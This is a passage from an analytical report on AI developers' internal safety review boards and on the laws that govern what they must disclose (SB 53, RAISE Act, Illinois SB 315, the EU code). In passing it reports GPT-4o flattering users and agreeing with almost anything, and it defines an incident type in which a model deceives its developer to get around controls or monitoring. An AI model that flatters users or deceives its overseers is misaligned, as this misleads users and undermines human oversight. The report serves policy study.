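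The trials were limited, and nobody has shown that they hurt anyone. The board's response does more to weaken the case for such boards. It had a right of approval, but according to Kokotajlo it learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, too late to use that right, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing Bing more widely. The episode also shows a weakness in joint boards, because OpenAI's reviewers had little control over Microsoft's engineers.

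In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the model had scored well in formal tests and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released the update despite the warning. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that it had made the wrong decision and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff faced the same difficulty, because their concerns were hard to measure and had to compete with precise targets.

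Meta's reviewers approved rules that allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules were in an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots could acceptably say. Reuters published parts of it in August 2025. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

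The approval does not prove that the chief ethicist had read and agreed with every example in such a long document. The rules also set the limits of acceptable answers rather than describing the answers Meta preferred. But catching an example like this is a basic task for an ethics reviewer and required no special knowledge of AI. Giving Meta's reviewers a veto would not have helped, because they would have had to recognise the problem before using it. Meta removed the passages after a news organisation asked about them.

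These three failures need different remedies. Microsoft needed to prevent its engineers from starting the test without the board's approval. OpenAI's managers needed a rule requiring them to take the testers' doubts seriously, and they later promised to adopt one. Meta probably needed someone from outside the company to read the rules.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Reviewers who expect to lose their job or team if they object have a reason to stay quiet. The disputed break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team could look like a warning to them. The Financial Times reported that it happened at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company described it as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

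Neither side disputes that the work was divided among senior staff in existing teams, according to Constantin, who covered the report for The Next Web and later acknowledged that the site should have asked OpenAI for comment first. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

There is no evidence that OpenAI was punishing the team for an objection. Specialists who work closer to the engineers may hear about problems sooner. The change could still weaken the reviewers, because specialists spread across the company may each have to argue for a delay with their own manager, rather than as a team with its own leader. About a week after the reported change, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, so the new arrangement did not prevent it from acting on an unwelcome test result.

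### The three dismissed researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reports that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. None is known to have sat on a review body, but all three did work that review depends on. Korbak had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Balesni tested whether models behaved as intended.

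OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it called this a breach of trust, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what any of them had done.

The researchers gave more detail in their letter, which they addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council:

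- **Korbak** had needed close contact with METR to build trust during the investigation. OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work, and he had tried to follow them as they stood. He said elsewhere that the company had told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR.
- **Balesni** had been working with other AI companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. Board members and senior executives knew about this, and he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to Koch, he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
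- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruitment work. She had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and wrote that the leak had undermined their work.

Both accounts could be largely true. An employee who tells an outside safety organisation more than the rules allow has mishandled information and has also spoken to a safety organisation. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping secrets, since some of what its safety staff know would help criminals or competitors, and an employer usually can't publish its evidence against former employees. But OpenAI's account is too vague for anyone to check, while the researchers' is specific enough for OpenAI to rebut.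 It is also odd that OpenAI explained all three cases in the same words, since Wang's, as she describes it, has little in common with the other two.

The timing of the dismissals looks bad for OpenAI. Koch, who works with AI whistleblowers, pointed out that they came two days after the company's president signed a White House accord committing it to work with an outside evaluator. Less than three weeks earlier, Altman had promised evaluators the same access as an employee. The timing does not show that OpenAI dismissed the three to weaken that promise, and a company trying to do so quietly would have chosen a different week.

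The effect on other employees may matter more than the motive. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people they used to work with had become afraid to speak, because conduct that seemed normal a month earlier could now get someone fired. Their account is not neutral, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff. But the concern is reasonable even if every dismissal was justified, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would also protect the company's secrets.

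If internal boards mainly protect reputation, companies should tend to remove people who object. The three dismissals at OpenAI fit that prediction better than the end of Google's advisory council or the resignations at Axon, where nobody was dismissed for objecting. They don't confirm it, because OpenAI had assigned the three their work and, by their account, its leaders supported it. The board committee could settle much of the dispute without revealing secrets by investigating whether OpenAI had followed its own rules and publishing its conclusion.

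### Why a lack of refusals proves little

No internal board at a major AI developer is publicly known to have refused a release against the chief executive's wishes. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. There are too few known cases to conclude that these boards never refuse anything.

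Suppose a strict board would refuse 5% of the projects it sees, and each decision is independent. The chance that it would approve 20 projects in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%, even though it is willing to refuse.

A symbolic board that never refuses anything would always have that record, so the 20 approvals are weak evidence for the critics. Someone who began by thinking the board was equally likely to be strict or symbolic should now put the chance that it is symbolic at about 74%. The strict board's chance of having refused nothing would fall below 5% only after 59 reviews. A developer that releases ten important models a year would need almost six years to reach that number, and by then it would probably have replaced the board's members and rules.

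Secrecy weakens the evidence further. If only half of the strict board's refusals became public, outsiders would see no refusals among 20 projects about 60% of the time. If the company published none, outsiders could infer nothing from the absence of reported refusals.

The calculation also assumes that a board's strictness doesn't affect which projects reach it, but teams expecting a strict review may fix or drop a bad idea first. Managers of a symbolic board can claim that this happens often, and nobody can check the claim without records of the abandoned projects.

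Similarly, research ethics committees rarely refuse a study outright. They much more often ask the researcher to change it, such as by rewriting a consent form or adding a way for participants to get help. Counting only refusals would make these committees look nearly useless. But changes can be trivial or self-serving, as the Kingston case suggests, so an AI developer's board deserves credit only for changes that made the product safer.

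Refusals can make a board look more effective than it is. A board could reject a few minor experiments that no manager cared about and still approve every important model. A high refusal rate might also mean that the company sends the board bad proposals, or that the board is too cautious. How much the company loses from a board's refusals is more informative than how many there are.

### The record a working board would leave

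A working board would leave traces that a symbolic one would find hard to fake. The most useful records would show:

- what the reviewers recommended, with a date, before managers made the decision;
- what managers then did, and their reasons whenever they disagreed;
- which changes the reviewers required, and a later test of whether the product team had made them;
- what each approval assumed, and what the company would stop if an assumption proved false;
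- how long any delay lasted and what it cost;
- whether reviewers who objected kept their jobs, their staff and their access to information.

Dates matter because they help separate reviewers' influence from outside pressure. If a committee advised against a release on Monday and a newspaper reported the problem on Thursday, the newspaper did not cause the committee's advice. For the September pause, OpenAI's incident report shows that the first stop came before the publicity, but it does not identify which person or body proposed the wider stop.

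Disagreements between reviewers and managers are the most revealing cases, because a delay that both wanted would probably have happened without the board. Axon provides an unusually clear example. Its board voted against the Taser drone, and the chief executive announced it anyway. If an AI developer changed its plans after a similar vote, even that one case would be the best evidence yet that an internal board can restrain a company, and stronger evidence than a long list of approvals.

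In September, OpenAI proposed ways to document the safety of training runs, and admitted that it could not yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The company could easily include the reviewers' recommendation and the managers' response in each document. It would then have a record of objections as well as risks, written before anyone knew how the run would turn out.

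## What each kind of reviewer must disclose

A written record of reviewers' objections helps the public only if someone outside the company can read it. US research ethics committees must keep such a record and show it to federal inspectors. AI developers must now publish far more about their safety rules and test results than a university committee publishes about its work, but no American law makes them reveal what their reviewers advised.

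### The ethics committee's minutes

Under the Common Rule, an ethics committee's minutes must show who attended, what the committee decided, and how many members voted for, voted against or abstained. The minutes must also give the committee's reasons for refusing a study or requiring changes, and summarise any disputed issue and how the members resolved it. The institution must keep these records for at least three years, and federal officials can inspect and copy them.

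Regulators take missing minutes seriously. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, they suspended nearly all federally funded research on people there for several days. The failings they listed included a lack of minutes for many review committee meetings.

The public sees much less. No federal rule requires a committee to publish its minutes or its refusals. Researchers must post one approved consent form online for each federally funded clinical trial, which shows what the committee accepted but not what its members argued about. State records laws may give outsiders some access at public universities, as freedom of information requests helped Hedgecoe in Britain. Some secrecy is justified, because research proposals contain unpublished ideas and members may speak more frankly in private.

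An AI developer that copied this system would therefore not become much more open to the public. But if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had to keep minutes to the same standard, a government inspector could read how its members voted on GPT-6 Astra and why, and find out whether management had overruled them.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

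- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a transparency report no later than the release of each new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

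The framework must describe how the company reviews test results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. It must also describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure staff follow the framework.

The law requires companies to disclose less about any particular review. The transparency report must summarise the company's risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken to comply with the framework. If the framework requires a committee's approval, the company would probably have to mention that the committee gave it. But the law does not require the company to disclose votes, dissents or advice that the chief executive rejected. OpenAI could comply for Astra without revealing what its advisory group recommended.

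A developer can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason for redaction, but companies can still leave out their reviewers' objections because they don't have to publish them.

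Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report containing anonymised, combined information about incidents. Developers must report only four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer would have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody is known to have been hurt, only if it met that last definition.

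Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

### Protection for reviewers who speak

SB 53 gives reviewers another way to make an objection known. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that should include many of the staff who review advanced models. The company may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use a contract to stop them from reporting it.

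Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company must share the reports at least quarterly with its directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. If an internal board's members are directors, they could learn a good deal from these reports that managers don't tell them.

If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that a protected report contributed to it, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. This standard is demanding, so a vague explanation for a dismissal would be risky in court.

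But the protection depends on whom the employee tells. The law covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and colleagues with the authority to investigate. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators. OpenAI appears to have accused one of its dismissed researchers of giving METR too much information. An employee who did that could not rely on this law alone, though California's general whistleblower law might still help.

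### New York's changes and Illinois's auditors

New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and rewrote it before it took effect. The earlier version required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to let state officials see unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the audit, follows California's law closely, and has no section on whistleblowers.

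Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical, and they do cover the same topics, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company that wrote only that it consults experts as appropriate might find this harder to defend in New York.

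New York also requires faster incident reports, within 72 hours, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but not the members of its safety committee. The attorney general has set up a unit to lead enforcement (PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* (2026)).

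The most promising part of New York's law lets the new office that administers it consider further publication requirements if they would make AI safer or more transparent. The state has not yet used this power, but the office could plausibly, without waiting for the legislature, require developers to report whether a review body had objected to a release.

Illinois restored the audit that New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, and its audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill's formal title, the audits begin in 2028, as does the duty to publish a framework. An audit works as follows:

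1. The developer hires a third party with relevant expertise. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.
3. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, and explains any material deviation. The report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel".
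4. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Of the requirements in the three state laws, the assessment of internal controls comes closest to testing whether reviewers have real power. An auditor could report that a safety officer has an impressive title but no staff, or that managers regularly release models before the officer has finished reviewing them. The law does not require the auditor to list the officer's recommendations, so much will depend on how thorough auditors choose to be. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

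State officials may see little more of the audit than the public does. The developer sends them the redacted copy and can also redact what they ask to see, whereas an inspector can read an ethics committee's minutes unredacted. Another section of the act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the act does not explain how.

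Illinois allows the same penalties as New York, and includes protections for whistleblowers much like California's but without the special burden of proof.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU gives its regulator more information than the public about how a company decided to release a model. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", the danger that such models will cause large-scale harm. Companies can comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may choose another way. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules on systemic risk would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

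A company that signs must write a safety framework and notify the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The framework describes who is responsible for assessing and reducing systemic risk, and whether outsiders such as governments can influence a decision to go ahead (Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reports that signatories also promise to base each "go/no-go" decision on whether the risks are acceptable, and to assign responsibility for oversight at every level of the organisation.

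Before releasing a model, the company must send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators' findings influenced the decision. The code does not explicitly require the company to attach its safety committee's recommendation. But if the committee had advised against the release, the company would struggle to describe its decision honestly without mentioning that.

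The AI Office must keep confidential information secret. The company publishes a summary of its framework and model report only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. A European citizen may therefore learn less from the code than a Californian does from SB 53, even though the regulator in Brussels knows more.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A false or misleading answer to a request can itself lead to a fine.

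The Hugging Face break-in showed why the EU needs to ask companies for information. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the experts who drafted the code had called for in 2025.

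The table compares what these rules reveal about a review body's decisions.

| Rules | What the public learns | What officials can learn | Redactions | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Common Rule | Usually nothing | Votes, reasons and disputes, from the minutes | None for federal inspectors | Suspension of federally funded research |
| California's SB 53 | The review process, and a summary of steps taken for each model | Summaries of internal risks, incident reports and whistleblowers' reports | Trade secrets, security, public safety or legal duties | $1 million per violation |
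| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California, in more detail | Summaries of internal risks and incident reports | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as in California, plus an audit of internal controls from 2028 | Much the same as in California; officials may get only a redacted audit | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
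| EU AI Act and code | A summary, only if needed to assess or reduce risk | How the company decided to release the model | Sensitive information, in public summaries | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### How a promise becomes a liability

A company that ignored its own safety framework used to risk little more than bad publicity. All three state laws now penalize a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." They also prohibit the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

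Suppose a developer promises in its framework that no model will go on sale until its safety committee has reviewed the test results. A competitor announces a launch, so managers release their model two days before the committee meets. The company then states in its transparency report that it followed the framework. California's attorney general could seek one penalty for the skipped review and another for the false statement. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois should also record the skipped review as a deviation, and the company would have to publish that finding unless it could justify a redaction.

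The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was of this kind, since it accused OpenAI of not following its own published rules. Under these laws, a watchdog group can collect evidence and ask the attorney general to act, but none of the three states lets members of the public sue, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Consumer protection law can apply even where no AI law does. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A developer might be making such a claim if it advertised that independent reviewers approved every model when managers could ignore those reviewers. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order that makes later violations expensive. Facebook's $5 billion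 penalty in 2019 was so large partly because the company had violated a 2012 order.

Securities law separately protects investors by forbidding materially false statements to people buying or selling a company's shares, including shares in private companies. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. It did not admit or deny the findings. An AI developer that told investors its safety board had cleared a model, while concealing the board's objections, could face a similar case.

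General statements about ethics are much safer for the company. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had defrauded shareholders by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was violating it. The court considered the code aspirational, not a factual claim that everyone obeyed it. By the same reasoning, "we take safety seriously" carries little legal risk, far less than "our committee must approve every release."

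Shareholders can sometimes see a board's records as well. Under Delaware law, which applies to OpenAI and Anthropic because they are incorporated there, a shareholder with a proper purpose can ask to inspect the minutes of the board and its committees. After contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015, shareholders obtained records that showed no board committee for food safety and no regular board discussion of it. They used them to sue the directors for failing to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risk, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed.

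That ruling gives directors of an AI company a strong reason to set up a safety committee and keep good minutes. It gives them less reason to make the committee powerful, because courts rarely hold directors liable if they have a reasonable oversight system and use it. Edelman observed a similar pattern in employment law.

These liabilities create a real legal risk for a company that advertises a review and skips it, or claims an approval it never received. But a company whose committee meets on schedule and approves everything has kept its promise, and apart from the Illinois audit, the state laws contain little that would catch such a committee.

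### Companies still write the rules

The main objection to the American laws is that a developer chooses the standard that regulators will hold it to. The threat of a penalty for breaking its promises may therefore encourage it to promise less. That may be why OpenAI's newer framework leaves out the promise to halt development of a Critical model.

A company can also rewrite its framework after a dispute with its reviewers. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission. The company could therefore remove a committee's veto and release the model the committee opposed before the public learned of the change.

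Penalties in the state laws are small for developers large enough to face the full requirements. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue, and delaying a major release by a few days could easily cost more. The EU's maximum fine rises with worldwide turnover, reaching €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

The objection is weaker against the EU's code, because signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework and have to justify the level of risk they accept. A regulator can reject that justification. But Europeans have to trust the AI Office to notice a bad justification, and the experts who drafted the code warned in 2025 that the office needed many more staff and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

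Redaction is a separate problem because in every system the developer makes the first decision about what to remove from public documents. Developers must explain each redaction, which helps, and keep the originals for five years in case a prosecutor wants them. Having an independent person check the redactions would help more. The auditor in Illinois could do this for a company's earlier documents, but the company redacts the auditor's own report before publishing it.

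The state laws are still an improvement on voluntary frameworks, because a company that publishes a procedure and then ignores it now faces legal risk. They would do more to expose symbolic boards if each transparency report had to name the body that reviewed the model, give its recommendation and state whether managers followed it. None of this would require a company to publish dangerous technical details.

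### The White House accord

The developers' promises to the federal government carry no comparable penalties. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to establish strong internal controls and have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls worked. Each company would also create a board committee to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

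On paper, the accord goes further than the state laws in one respect, because none of them requires a board committee. It would also bring in an auditor before Illinois does. But Trump called it "morally binding", and no court can enforce a moral obligation. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the audit reports go to a committee of the company's own directors. The accord would give regulators no right to check whether the directors had acted on the reports.

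Trump said about ten people would join a committee to oversee the whole enterprise, and he would name someone to oversee the agreement. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

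The accord may gain some legal force indirectly. If a large developer falsely claimed that its auditor had approved its controls, California could treat the claim as a misleading statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that did nothing and made no claims would be much harder to pursue. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and doing so would close that gap.

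### Ethics committees that the law requires or recognises

China and South Korea have instead written company ethics committees into law. China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review took effect in December 2023. They require companies, universities and research institutes that work on AI to set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including people of different sexes and someone from outside the organisation. Research covered by the rules cannot start without approval, and a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present.

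The organisation must register its committee on a national platform within 30 days of creating it and submit an annual report on its work. Some projects also need a second review by experts convened by a government department. These projects include highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. In August 2025 China's industry ministry published more detailed draft rules for applying the system to AI.

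A Chinese company therefore cannot close its ethics committee, as Google closed its advisory council, while it does research that needs one. Starting a project without approval breaks the rules even if the project harms nobody. But the company still appoints the committee, and the annual report goes to the government. The list of projects that need a second review also reflects the state's interests, since it includes algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and these might threaten a government more than its citizens. How well a legal duty to review research protects the public depends on the mandate that lawmakers choose.

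South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows but does not require companies to set up a "private autonomous AI ethics committee". The committee's role is to check that the company's work follows ethical principles and to look into safety and human rights. Its members cannot all be of one sex, and they must include someone qualified to judge social and ethical questions and someone who does not work for the organisation. The company decides most other matters, including how the committee operates.

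The act does not require companies to have an ethics committee. It sets fines of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for breaching certain other duties, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing them. Legal recognition could still make it harder for a company to present a purely internal committee as independent, because customers and journalists can compare it with the minimum in the act. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members all work for the company, would not meet that minimum.
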